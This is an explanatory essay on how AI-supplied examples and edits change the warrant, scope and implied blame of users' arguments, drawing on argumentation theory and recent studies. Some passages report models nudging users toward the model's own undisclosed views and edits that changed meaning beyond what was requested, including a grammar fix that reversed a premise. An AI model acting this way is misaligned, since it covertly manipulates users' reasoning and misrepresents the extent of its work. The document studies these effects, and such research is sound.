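# How AI-Generated Illustrative Examples Change the Argument a User Thinks They Are Making

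## What an example does in an argument

An illustrative example is a particular case, real or invented, that someone offers to support or clarify a general claim. Writers take examples from friends, editors and books, and now also from AI assistants such as ChatGPT. A user might paste in a paragraph, ask for a fuller version, and get back the same opinion with a story added. The story may fit the opinion but not the user's reason for holding it. The user is then making a different argument, and may not notice because the opinion hasn't changed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT and that writing is among its leading uses, so even if this happened rarely, there would be a great many cases.

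### Claim, ground and warrant

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin imagines someone asserting that Harry is a British subject. When a listener asks what supports this, the speaker answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. The assertion is the claim, and the fact supporting it is the ground (Toulmin calls it "data"). The listener may accept the ground and still ask how it leads to the claim. More facts about Harry will not answer that question. The speaker needs a general rule, which Toulmin calls a warrant, that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject.

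Many warrants have exceptions. A qualifier such as "presumably" or "probably" shows how strongly the warrant supports the claim, and a rebuttal gives the circumstances in which that support would fail, for example if neither of Harry's parents was British or if he has since changed nationality. The sixth part of the model is the backing. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their introduction to a volume of essays on Toulmin, describe it as the reply to someone who doubts the warrant itself. In Harry's case, the backing would be the nationality statutes.

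People seldom state their warrants, which is the point that matters most for borrowed examples. In Toulmin's words, "data are appealed to explicitly, warrants implicitly", so the reader has to supply the rule, and usually more than one rule will do. In *Toulmin's Warrants*, Hitchcock (2002) discusses the familiar argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The rule might be that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal, that anything no more dangerous than some other legal thing should be legal, or that a less dangerous thing should have whatever social status the more dangerous thing has. The ground and the claim fit all three rules. Hitchcock concludes that the useful question is whether any of them is established, and that it is a mistake to ask which one the argument "really" assumes.

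Hitchcock makes that point about arguments whose author can't be consulted. In a drafting session, the author is present and can answer the question "how do you get there?" An added example tends to settle which warrant the argument uses before anyone asks, because it makes one possible warrant far more natural than the rest.

Some argumentation theorists doubt that the model works outside textbooks. Van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger objected in 1984 that in practice nobody can tell grounds from warrants. Hitchcock tested the distinction on 50 arguments sampled from the English-language monographs in a university library and could separate the two without difficulty in 49. Scholarly books are probably tidier than a draft letter to the council, so the success rate may be lower for everyday writing, but the distinction is usable.

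### Examples that establish, illustrations that clarify

In *The New Rhetoric*, Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca (1958) distinguish examples from illustrations, though everyday speech calls both "examples". In their strict sense, an example establishes a rule that the audience does not yet accept, while an illustration strengthens the audience's acceptance of a familiar rule by making it clearer and more vivid. An example therefore has to be beyond question, and the speaker should remove any details that might distract from the rule. An illustration can be doubtful or made up, and can include plenty of colourful detail, because the audience already knows the rule and uses it to interpret the case.

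Whether a case works as an example or as an illustration depends on the reader, and co-writing (composing a text while an AI system offers wording or ideas) involves at least two readers. The user already believes the claim, so they treat the assistant's case as an illustration and naturally judge it by whether it is vivid. A sceptical stranger who reads the finished text will treat the same case as an example that serves as evidence, and will ask whether it is true and typical. The user is probably less likely than the stranger to notice when a case supports the wrong rule.

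Even a careful writer can shift from one function to the other. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca point to Descartes, who argues that work done by one person is better than work done by many. His list of examples begins with buildings and cities, where his contemporaries would have agreed, and ends with claims about knowledge and judgment that only a reader who was already persuaded would accept.

An example can also determine what kind of issue is under discussion. *Is There A Topical Dimension To The Rhetorical Example?* (2002), a conference paper on argumentation, calls this the topical use, and its main example is the Bush administration's comparison of 11 September 2001 with Pearl Harbor. The comparison invited the public to see the attacks as the start of a war, to which the expected response is armed force. The paper argues that replacing one illustration with another changes how easily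 the audience grasps the same rule, while replacing a topical example changes how the audience understands the case itself.

### A constructed case: holiday lets

Suppose a user writes, "The city should limit short-term holiday lets, because they leave streets without neighbours who know each other." The first clause is the claim and the second is the ground. The unstated warrant is something like "a city may restrict a use of property that weakens ties among the people who live around it". The sentence has no qualifier, but a cautious version might add "in streets where such lets are common". A rebuttal might be that people there move away just as quickly for other reasons.

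The user asks for an example. An assistant could plausibly add any of these:

- (A) A landlord evicts a tenant in order to let the flat to tourists.
- (B) Guests in a holiday flat hold loud parties every weekend.
- (C) A street committee collapses because too few residents stay long enough to run it.

Each example is believable, is about holiday lets, and supports limits, so the text takes the same side in every version, but almost everything else differs.

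| | A: the eviction | B: the parties | C: the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant | A city may restrict a use of housing that drives people out of their homes | A city may restrict a use of property that disturbs people nearby | A city may restrict a use of property that wears away ties among residents |
| Scope | Lets that replaced a tenancy; a spare room or a family's second home falls outside | Lets with noisy guests; quiet ones fall outside | Streets where lets take up many of the homes, however quiet the guests |
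| Who is blamed | The landlord | The guests, and hosts who do not supervise them | Nobody in particular; the number of lets taken together |
| Natural remedy | Stronger protection against eviction | Noise rules, fines, a limit on group size | A cap on the share of homes in a street that owners may let to visitors |
| Strongest objection | Tenancy law can stop such evictions without touching other lets | Most guests are quiet, so the city should fine the noisy ones | Committees fail for many reasons, and neighbourliness is not the city's business |

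Only C keeps the user's reason. A cap on numbers would address what the user wrote about, but the other remedies would not, even if they worked perfectly. If every guest fell silent at ten o'clock, the street in B would still be full of strangers. If the city stopped all evictions, owners could still wait for tenants to choose to leave and then switch to tourists, so the street would thin out in the same way, but more slowly.

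C has problems of its own. It narrows "neighbours who know each other" to people who sit on a committee, and it uses one street to represent many. CNRS's *Example*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, gives a test for the second problem. One bird is enough to show how many wings birds have, because the number of wings is common to the kind, but weighing one pigeon is not a reliable way to find the average weight of pigeons. An opponent of the user would dispute whether the fate of a single committee is more like the number of wings or the weight.

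The warrant also depends on how the incident is told. Suppose the tenant in A had lived there for twenty years and held the spare keys for half the building. An account that dwells on the keys supports the user's reason well enough, but one that dwells on the removal van and the landlord's profit supports a different reason. This is presumably why Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca want examples pruned. They also observe that each further example alters the meaning of those already given. If the assistant adds B after C, the committee's collapse starts to look like one nuisance among several, and the implied rule widens to something like "holiday lets are bad for residents", which is easier to agree with but much harder to turn into a policy.

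### Four separate changes

Any of these additions may change the text, the writer's belief, the writer's memory of whose idea it was, and what readers infer, but some of these can change without the others.

The user might read the suggestion about parties, delete it, and send the original sentence to the council. The text has not changed, yet the user may now think of holiday lets mainly as a noise problem. Or the user might keep the parties in for colour without changing their own view, while the councillor who reads the letter concludes that the writer wants more noise patrols. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca note that it can be embarrassing for a speaker when listeners treat something as an example that the speaker did not offer as one. A user who writes with an AI risks similar embarrassment over material the AI supplied.

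Source memory, the memory of where an idea or a sentence came from, is a separate issue. Months later, the user may recall the parties as something they noticed themselves. They could make that error even if the example suited the argument perfectly, and the parties may have persuaded them even if they clearly remember that the assistant supplied the example.

Researchers have to measure the four changes separately, because a result on one is at most a hint about the others. Comparing drafts shows how the text changed, but not what happened in the writer's mind. To measure belief, researchers need to ask writers about their opinions, ideally with a comparison group who wrote without the assistant. To measure memory, they need to test writers later on who wrote what, and to measure inference, they need readers who have not seen the original draft.

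### How additions arrive

Assistants add material in several ways, which differ in how much of the user's reasoning is written down at the time.

An inline suggestion appears while the user is typing, so it can supply the reason for a claim before the user has written one, for example by completing "the city should limit holiday lets because". A request to expand comes after the user has written a reason, and it openly invites new material. In one student prompt quoted in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), "make this longer with better words" is followed by a single line about attending monthly meetings to plan library programmes. To lengthen that line, the assistant needs more content, and the student has given it almost none. In a prompt from *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), by contrast, the student asks for a rewording that adds details and then lists them (food, decorations,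 tent rentals, hired help), so the content remains the student's.

Language models alter the substance of drafts while editing them, although an edit seems the safest request because the user expects only the wording to change. In a brainstorming chat, the user asks for ideas before drafting and picks from a list, which at least gives them a chance to consider which reason is their own.

Users very often ask AI to edit text. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts from one week of February 2026 on Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and almost a quarter were requests to edit text. Harvard D3, summarising a study of consumer ChatGPT messages up to mid-2025, reports that writing made up 40% of work-related messages and that about two-thirds of those were requests to modify existing text. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026)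 found that writing was the largest topic group in 37,845 conversations, but that group includes both editing supplied text and generating arguments. The mix varies with the task. In the story-writing experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 38% of requests were for editing, 30% for drafts and 14% for opinions or help with the story. All of these figures count requests, so they do not show how often a reply contained an example that nobody had requested.

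### When the changed argument is better

Changing an argument can improve it. By Hitchcock's standard, the step from ground to claim is sound if some established warrant covers it. The warrant "a city may protect people from losing their homes" probably has more law and public agreement behind it than "a city may protect acquaintance among neighbours". A user who sees the eviction example and decides that eviction is the more serious harm has found a stronger case for the same limits.

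Unsuitable examples can also help. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca recount an experiment by Eliasberg in which a child looks for cigarettes hidden under blue cards. The child gets into the habit of choosing blue without stating a rule, but quickly puts the rule into words when one blue card has nothing under it. The parties might likewise prompt the user to reply that noise is irrelevant and that silent strangers would be just as bad. That reply makes the warrant explicit, perhaps for the first time, and the user can then look for cases that fit it, such as a babysitting circle that lapsed or a building where nobody is left to hold a spare key. *The New Rhetoric* advises choosing very different cases under one rule to show readers which differences do not matter. Here, such cases would show that the argument was not about committees.

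Both good outcomes depend on the user seeing that the reason has changed. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca hold that choosing an example commits a speaker much as an admission would. A user who sends the eviction example to the council without noticing the change will have to answer the objection about tenancy law, and may not be able to.

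## What language models add to a draft and what they take out

Anything an assistant adds to a draft that the user didn't supply comes from patterns the model learned in training. These patterns make some examples much more likely than others and also affect what happens to the reasons and anecdotes already in the draft.

### Why the first example tends to be a typical one

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment), drawing one, and repeating. It learned these probabilities from a very large body of text, so words that often followed similar passages are likely to come up again. If a user writes that small shops deserve tax relief and asks for an example, the model will usually offer a bakery or a bookshop, because these presumably appear in such passages far more often than key-cutters. A model trained only in this way would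 still occasionally offer a key-cutter, because it draws words in proportion to their frequency.

Developers train this "base" model further before they release it. They fine-tune it on sample conversations and then apply preference training, in which people or other models rate answers and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more probable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this second step favours the typical, because people tend to like and trust text that is familiar and easy to process. They write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

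r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the base model gives it, and ε is noise. If α is positive, raters reward an answer for being typical over and above its usefulness.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had equal correctness scores, but the more typical one tended to score higher on helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they used one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 when they used another. Helpfulness depends on more than correctness, so some of this may reflect a preference for clear writing, which is also fairly predictable.

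Preference training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the base model. The best the trained model can then do is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, as is often the case with requests for an illustration, the exponential term is the same for all of them and only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the base model would offer three equally good examples with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and α is twice β, so that γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives about 88.5%, 11% and 0.4%. The rarest example goes from appearing once in 10 requests to about once in 240.

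Raters are only part of the cause. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of answers at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. In the line trained for step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning alone removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, and preference training removed another 4%. In the line trained for direct answers, fine-tuning removed 38% and preference training another 23%. The reasoning line had learned from the outputs of only two other models, which probably explains why it lost so much variety during fine-tuning.

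A loss of variety in meaning can be hard to notice when the wording varies. On story prompts, the reasoning model's range of vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one index, while its range of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on another. A user who asks twice may therefore get the same idea in different words. The typical answer is still often good. Both trained lines beat the base model in more than 97% of story comparisons judged by another language model.

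An example that is typical for a model may not be typical for people. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared the examples that Italian speakers and language models most readily gave for everyday categories. Their top-five lists matched by at most 24%. The chihuahua was in people's top five for dogs, but the models tended to leave it out. Five models had the bulldog in their top five, though it is rarer than the chihuahua in Italian text, so frequency in text evidently doesn't fully explain the models' choices.

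### How similar the answers are across models

If different models learn from similar text and similar ratings, switching assistants may not produce a different example. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from chatbot logs, 15.2% of which asked for brainstorming or ideas. They put 100 of these queries to more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail, and collected 50 answers per model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored each pair for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave identical mottos for a self-help page.

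In one example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. The 1,250 answers formed two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Their main objection is that the original study compared its similarity scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated queries, which average between 0.1 and 0.2, although any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same query, the median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs of real answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the answers do converge, but considerably less than the raw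 scores suggest.

They also had a language model label what each of 750 new answers, from 15 models, compared time to, rather than relying on similarity scores. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6% (some answers offered several metaphors). In 2,150 answers from the original study, a river appeared in 90.2%. The two clusters were therefore one dominant image and some rarer ones, which gives someone who wants an illustration hardly more variety than two clusters would. However, time was among the least diverse of the 12 topics they tested.

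Neither paper compares the models with human writers. People have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, and 50 human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but left out the submissions because they suspected that most came from language models.

### Western defaults

Even if models and people were equally repetitive, it would matter whose familiar cases the models repeat. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Each participant wrote three short pieces in English, about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, as well as an email asking for leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write with inline suggestions from GPT-4o or to write alone.

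The model gave American suggestions even though the researchers had not asked for them. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. For Indian participants, the first public figure it suggested was a Westerner in all but one case, and was never the person they ended up writing about. The model did switch to Indian suggestions when the text already gave Indian context, so a writer who starts with a specific case gets more fitting help than one who pauses after "my favourite food is".

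Weak evidence suggests that the defaults changed what people chose. No Indian participant writing alone named sushi, while three essays written with suggestions did. The share choosing Christmas barely changed, from 3 of 24 participants to 5 of 36. The share choosing an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%. With groups this small, any of these differences could be due to chance, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge.

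The evidence on how people wrote is somewhat better. The average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The significance test treats thousands of essay pairs as independent although they come from 118 people, so its very small p-value overstates the certainty. A classifier was also less accurate at telling Indian from American writers when they had suggestions, with accuracy falling from 90.6% to 83.5%. On the leave-request emails, which name no foods or festivals, it fell from 82.9% to 60%.

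The essays written with AI suggestions left out specific details. One participant writing alone about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and cows. An essay written with suggestions mentioned family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which would suit many festivals. Unassisted writers on biryani described the Malabar style and its accompaniments, while assisted writers wrote mostly about rich flavours and aromatic rice. Nothing in the assisted versions is false, but in an argument that a city should close its offices for Diwali, replacing worship with family gatherings would turn a case about religious freedom into one about leisure.

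### What happens to an essay

Inline suggestions add a few words at a time. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model writes or edits whole passages. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, including 12 who declined to use it for the essay. The researchers classed the other 27 as heavy users, meaning broadly that the model had generated at least 40% of their text.

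GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people writing without AI. This is a relative difference, so if 20% of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 34% of the heavy users' essays would be. The p-value is 0.017 in one place in the paper and below 0.036 in another, so the result is significant either way, but not overwhelmingly so.

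The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, so the comparison is not randomised. People with no firm view on money and happiness, or little wish to write about it, may be more likely to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The light users' essays resembled those of the control group, which Abdulhai and colleagues take as evidence that consulting a model without letting it write is fairly harmless. That could be right, but the essays would also look similar if people with clear opinions preferred to write their own. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would preserve the randomisation, but it would dilute any effect by including people who had access and never used the model.

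Heavy users' essays also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people writing alone drew more on personal experience. Pronouns fell by about half, which fits the loss of first-person stories. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else.

Replacing an anecdote with a statistic changes the ground and usually the warrant. Suppose someone writes that their parents were happiest in the years when they had least. A reader has to accept that one family's life can reveal something about happiness in general. If the assistant substitutes a survey linking income to life satisfaction, the reader has to accept that the survey measured the right thing and that the link is causal. The survey may well be better evidence for a general claim, but a writer who hasn't read it probably can't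 answer questions about it the way they can about their parents.

The editing experiment in the same paper avoids self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and the expert comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared the models' versions with the students' own revisions. They tried five instructions: general revision, minimal edits, grammar correction, completion and expansion.

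The students made small changes in many directions, while all three models made larger changes that moved the essays in much the same direction, towards support for self-driving cars. Completion and expansion caused the biggest shifts in meaning. But even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%.

A supposedly superficial grammar edit by Claude Haiku reversed a premise in a student's argument about self-driving cars. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. The edited version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but still concluded that America was not ready, so the premise now counted against the conclusion. The edit also removed "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently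 and enjoy their advantages, which turned an objection to the technology into advice on timing.

In another passage, a student compared self-driving cars to something out of *Back to the Future*. When asked to expand the text, Gemini removed this comparison, the passage's only concrete illustration, and referred to "futuristic fiction" instead. It also added a sentence about the cars' "complex dual potential".

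Abdulhai and colleagues describe changed conclusions as frequent, including under the grammar instruction, but they support this with selected passages, which do not show whether it happened in 5 of the 86 essays or in 50. The models were also given the expert's comments, some of which concerned claims and evidence, and this may have encouraged more than grammar correction. All three models were the smaller, cheaper versions in their families, and newer models have since overtaken them. Heavy users' essays on money were more often neutral, but the edited essays on cars became more favourable, so the direction of change seems to depend on the topic or the task.

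The paper's last dataset covers about 18,000 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Each of the 9,000 papers reviewed had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed entirely to a model. The AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability, while human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a lack of clarity. According to the abstract, AI reviews scored papers a full point higher, but the averages in the results are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of only 0.3. The difference in criteria is more relevant here because two reviewers can recommend the same decision for different reasons.

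### When the model has a side of its own

A shift towards one conclusion may mean that models push opinions of their own. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, each question with two opposing answers. The topics were public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. The researchers first made each model choose an answer to each question six times, and treated its usual choice as the model's own side. That choice shows how the model behaves under one kind of prompt and may not reflect a belief.

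The researchers then asked for help in three ways, using fresh conversations. In the advocacy prompt, they asked for the strongest argument for a given side. In the hypothetical prompt, they presented the question as one somebody had asked the user, mentioned which way the user was leaning, and asked for help thinking it through. In the advice prompt, they did the same for a decision the user had to make personally. Two other language models scored every reply from −4 to +4, with a positive score always meaning that the reply favoured the replying model's own side.

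Each question therefore yields two scores, one for a user who leans towards the model's side and one for a user who leans the other way. Own influence, m, is the mean of the two scores. Ask influence, d, is half their difference. Suppose the replies score +3 when the user agrees with the model and −1 when the user disagrees. Then m = (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and d = (3 − (−1))/2 = 2. The replies mostly follow the user, but each is one point closer to the model's side than an even-handed adviser's would be. A model that always argued the user's side at full strength would have d = 4 and m = 0. One that ignored the user and argued its own side at full strength would have m = 4 and d = 0.

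A real pair from the paper roughly follows that second pattern, but more weakly. Claude Sonnet 5 itself favoured keeping a small team's code in a single repository. Its reply to a user leaning towards several repositories scored +2.5, and its reply to a user leaning towards one scored +2.0, which gives m = 2.25 and d = −0.25. Both replies offered to "pressure-test" the user's view, and neither stated a preference.

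In advocacy, all six models argued whichever side they were given, with an average d of 3.87 and m close to zero. In the hypothetical version, every model followed the user less and favoured its own side more. In the advice version, d fell by about another half a point while m stayed put. The models differed sharply from one another, even on public policy, where their own influence was weakest:

| Model | Own influence (m) | Ask influence (d) | Replies with no verdict |
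|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

These are the results for the hypothetical prompts. Grok opened all its replies on cancelling student debt with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Ministral, Qwen and GPT largely built on the user's view. Sonnet and Muse mostly declined to reach a conclusion, though apparently for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. The models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy.

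Replies seldom presented a view as the model's own unless the prompt asked for a first-person argument. In that advocacy version, 99% did, compared with 8% in the hypothetical version and 15% in the advice version. Among hypothetical replies that criticised the user's position one-sidedly, 85% did not mention that the model had a view. Sonnet disclosed one in 42% of such replies and Muse in none. One-sided criticism was also more common when the user disagreed with the model's own side (46% of replies) than when they agreed (16%).

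Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the three models with public weights. A simple classifier could identify Ministral's own side on policy questions from this activity with 88% accuracy, against 53% for guessing, although the model's replies followed the user almost completely. Pushing the activity in the opposite direction reversed the hypothetical replies of Ministral and Qwen but left advocacy unchanged. So the lean appears to be present whatever the task, and the type of request determines whether it shows in the text.

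This is partly reassuring for someone drafting an argument. Asking an assistant to "expand this paragraph" is closer to asking for advocacy than for advice, so the assistant will probably stay on the user's side. But the scores measure only which side a reply supports, so they would not distinguish the holiday-let example that keeps the user's reason from the two that replace it. The study also used only one English template for each kind of prompt, and language models judged the replies without a human check on the scores.

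### The user's own words as a cue

A draft gives the model the user's vocabulary and assumptions as well as their position. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly these cues affect the answers of ten models on ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one test, they paired questions that differed only in a contested term, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In another, they varied the premise, so a question about immigration might mention either pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth.

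The models' answers moved towards the side the wording suggested. On a five-point scale, the average gap between the two versions was 0.74 points for terms and 1.14 for premises. Changing the term alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. These rates average multiple-choice and free-text answers. In free text alone, which is closer to drafting, they were 9.8% and 1.2%. The open-weight rate in free text ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on which of three language models scored the answers.

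Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. A contested label implies a description of the case, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that the paired terms are not strict synonyms. A model that answers a question about growth by discussing growth is also doing roughly what the user asked. The effect becomes a problem when the user chose the word without thinking about it. If a user writes "illegal immigrants" in a letter about overcrowded housing because the local paper uses that phrase, and then asks for a supporting example, the model may well supply one about law-breaking. This is an extrapolation from the study, which measured political stance and did not collect examples.

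The findings on cues and on models' own opinions are compatible. In Pradhan and colleagues' notation, a response to the user's wording would mostly show up in d, and a model can have both a substantial d and a substantial m, as Grok does. An example in a reply may therefore reflect the draft's vocabulary, the model's own lean, and what was common in its training text, but the user sees only the example.

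### Nobody seems to have counted the examples

No study found so far gives models a set of claims, asks for an example of each, and classifies the examples they choose. The closest is Schaeffer and colleagues' count of time metaphors, but those answers illustrated a topic rather than supporting an argument. Agarwal and colleagues recorded which foods, festivals and people the model suggested first, again without a claim to support. In similar work on fiction, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes invented names that recur across stories, such as Elara in the output of Google's Gemma models. Abdulhai and colleagues did classify material in arguments, but by broad type, so anecdotes about eviction and noise would fall into the same category.

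A suitable study would not be especially difficult. Researchers could write claims with the reason stated, have several models add an example to each, and ask readers who had not seen the original reason which principle the example relies on. They would also need people without access to AI to write examples for the same claims, since a person who hears that small shops deserve tax relief may think of a bakery, just as a model might.

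## How a single example changes the scope of a claim and who is blamed

When an argument for tax relief on small shops uses a bakery as its example, the reader has to work out whether the relief is for bakeries or for every small shop. The writer seldom says which, so the reader infers it from the example. The example can also affect how common the reader thinks the problem is and whom they blame for it. The relevant experiments come from psychology and communication research. Participants played guessing games, or read and watched news stories and campaign messages that researchers had prepared. None of them had an AI add an example to their own text, so applying the results to co-writing is an extrapolation.

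### Why one case narrows a claim

Suppose the user who wants the city to limit short-term holiday lets accepts an example about a flat that an investor lets by the night. A councillor could take the claim to cover every kind of holiday let or only investor-owned flats. The example fits both readings but slightly favours the narrower one, because a user who meant every kind could have picked a spare room, a houseboat or a family home that stands empty in August, while a user who meant only investor-owned flats would have needed an example like this one.

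This reasoning is known as the size principle. It belongs to a model of generalisation by the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, which Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, count among the leading ones. In symbols,

P(h | n examples) ∝ P(h) / |h|^n

where h is a reading of the claim, P(h) is its prior (how likely the reader thought it before seeing any examples) and |h| is its size, the number of kinds of case it covers. The formula applies to readings that include all the examples. Any reading that leaves one out drops to zero.

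Suppose there are 100 kinds of holiday let, 20 of which are investor-owned flats, and the councillor first gives the broad reading a probability of 0.7 and the narrow one 0.3. These numbers are invented. Each reading's weight is its prior probability divided, once for each example, by the number of kinds of let it covers. The narrow reading's new probability is its share of the total weight.

| Investor-owned examples | Weight of broad reading | Weight of narrow reading | Probability of narrow reading |
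|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| One | 0.7/100 = 0.007 | 0.3/20 = 0.015 | 0.68 |
| Two | 0.7/100² = 0.00007 | 0.3/20² = 0.00075 | 0.91 |

Each example multiplies the odds on the narrow reading by five, because the broad reading covers five times as many cases. After two examples, the councillor thinks there is about a 9% chance that the user wants any limit on the family home in August.

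If the second example is another investor's flat, the probability of the narrow reading rises to 0.91. If it is a spare room, the probability falls to zero, because the narrow reading covers only investor-owned flats. Explicit wording also helps keep the claim broad. If the draft had said "all short-term lets, including spare rooms", the councillor might start with a probability of only 0.02 for the narrow reading. One investor's flat would then raise it to 0.09, and two would raise it to 0.34.

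Some evidence suggests that people do narrow their guesses in this way. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe experiments in which children and adults learned a new word from either one example or three. Those who saw three applied the word to a smaller range of things. Learning a word is simpler than interpreting a letter about housing, though, and psychologists don't all expect more examples to have this effect. Hendrickson and colleagues point out that the leading models of categorisation and of generalisation make qualitatively different predictions. In models that classify a new case by adding up its resemblance to known cases, it is hard to explain why an extra example would ever make people more restrictive.

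### Examples that somebody chose to help

The size principle treats the example as a random draw from the cases the claim covers. People who want to be understood choose more carefully than that, and Shafto and colleagues extend the model to a teacher who knows the right answer and picks examples to help a learner find it. Their two equations depend on each other:

P_teacher(example | h) ∝ P_learner(h | example)^α

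P_learner(h | example) ∝ P_teacher(example | h) × P(h)

The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right reading, and the learner allows for this when interpreting them. The number α sets how strong the teacher's preference is. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random from the cases that fit. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout.

In the holiday-lets case, this makes the narrowing stronger, because the councillor thinks that if the user had meant spare rooms as well, they would have mentioned one. After seeing one investor's flat, she would give the broad reading a probability of only 0.32, while any of the other 80 kinds of let would make her certain of it. Knowing this, a helpful writer who meant the broad claim would choose an investor's flat about 7% of the time instead of 20%. A councillor who expects that much care will put the narrow reading at 0.85 after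 a single example. If writer and reader each allow for the other once more, it reaches 0.92, and further rounds bring it close to certainty.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 undergraduates with what they call the rectangle game. Eighteen of the students saw a rectangle on a board and marked points inside or outside it to help someone else locate it. Random choice would have spread the points evenly. Adjusted for area, 87% of these students' inside points were in the rectangle's corners and 97% of their outside points were close to its edge, as the model predicts.

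The students also played the learner. The researchers told two of the three groups that a teacher had chosen the points they saw. Given two inside points, these students tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners, which is about the smallest rectangle that could contain both. The third group, who picked points themselves without knowing the answer, showed no significant tendency to do this.

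A computer, not a teacher, had placed the points in the first two groups, using a small set of patterns. The students seem to have drawn tight rectangles because they believed someone who knew the answer had picked the points to help them. A reader of an AI-expanded draft may be making the same mistake.

### When the chooser does not know what the writer meant

An assistant that receives one sentence about holiday lets often can't tell which reading the user has in mind. Because its training favours typical cases, it may offer an investor's flat to nearly everyone who asks. Suppose it does so nine times in ten, whichever reading the user intends. The example is then equally likely under both readings, so the probability of the narrow reading should stay at 0.30. A councillor who mistakenly thinks the user picked the example will raise that probability to 0.68 if they assume the user picked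 at random from the cases they meant, or to 0.85 or more if they assume the user picked it to be helpful.

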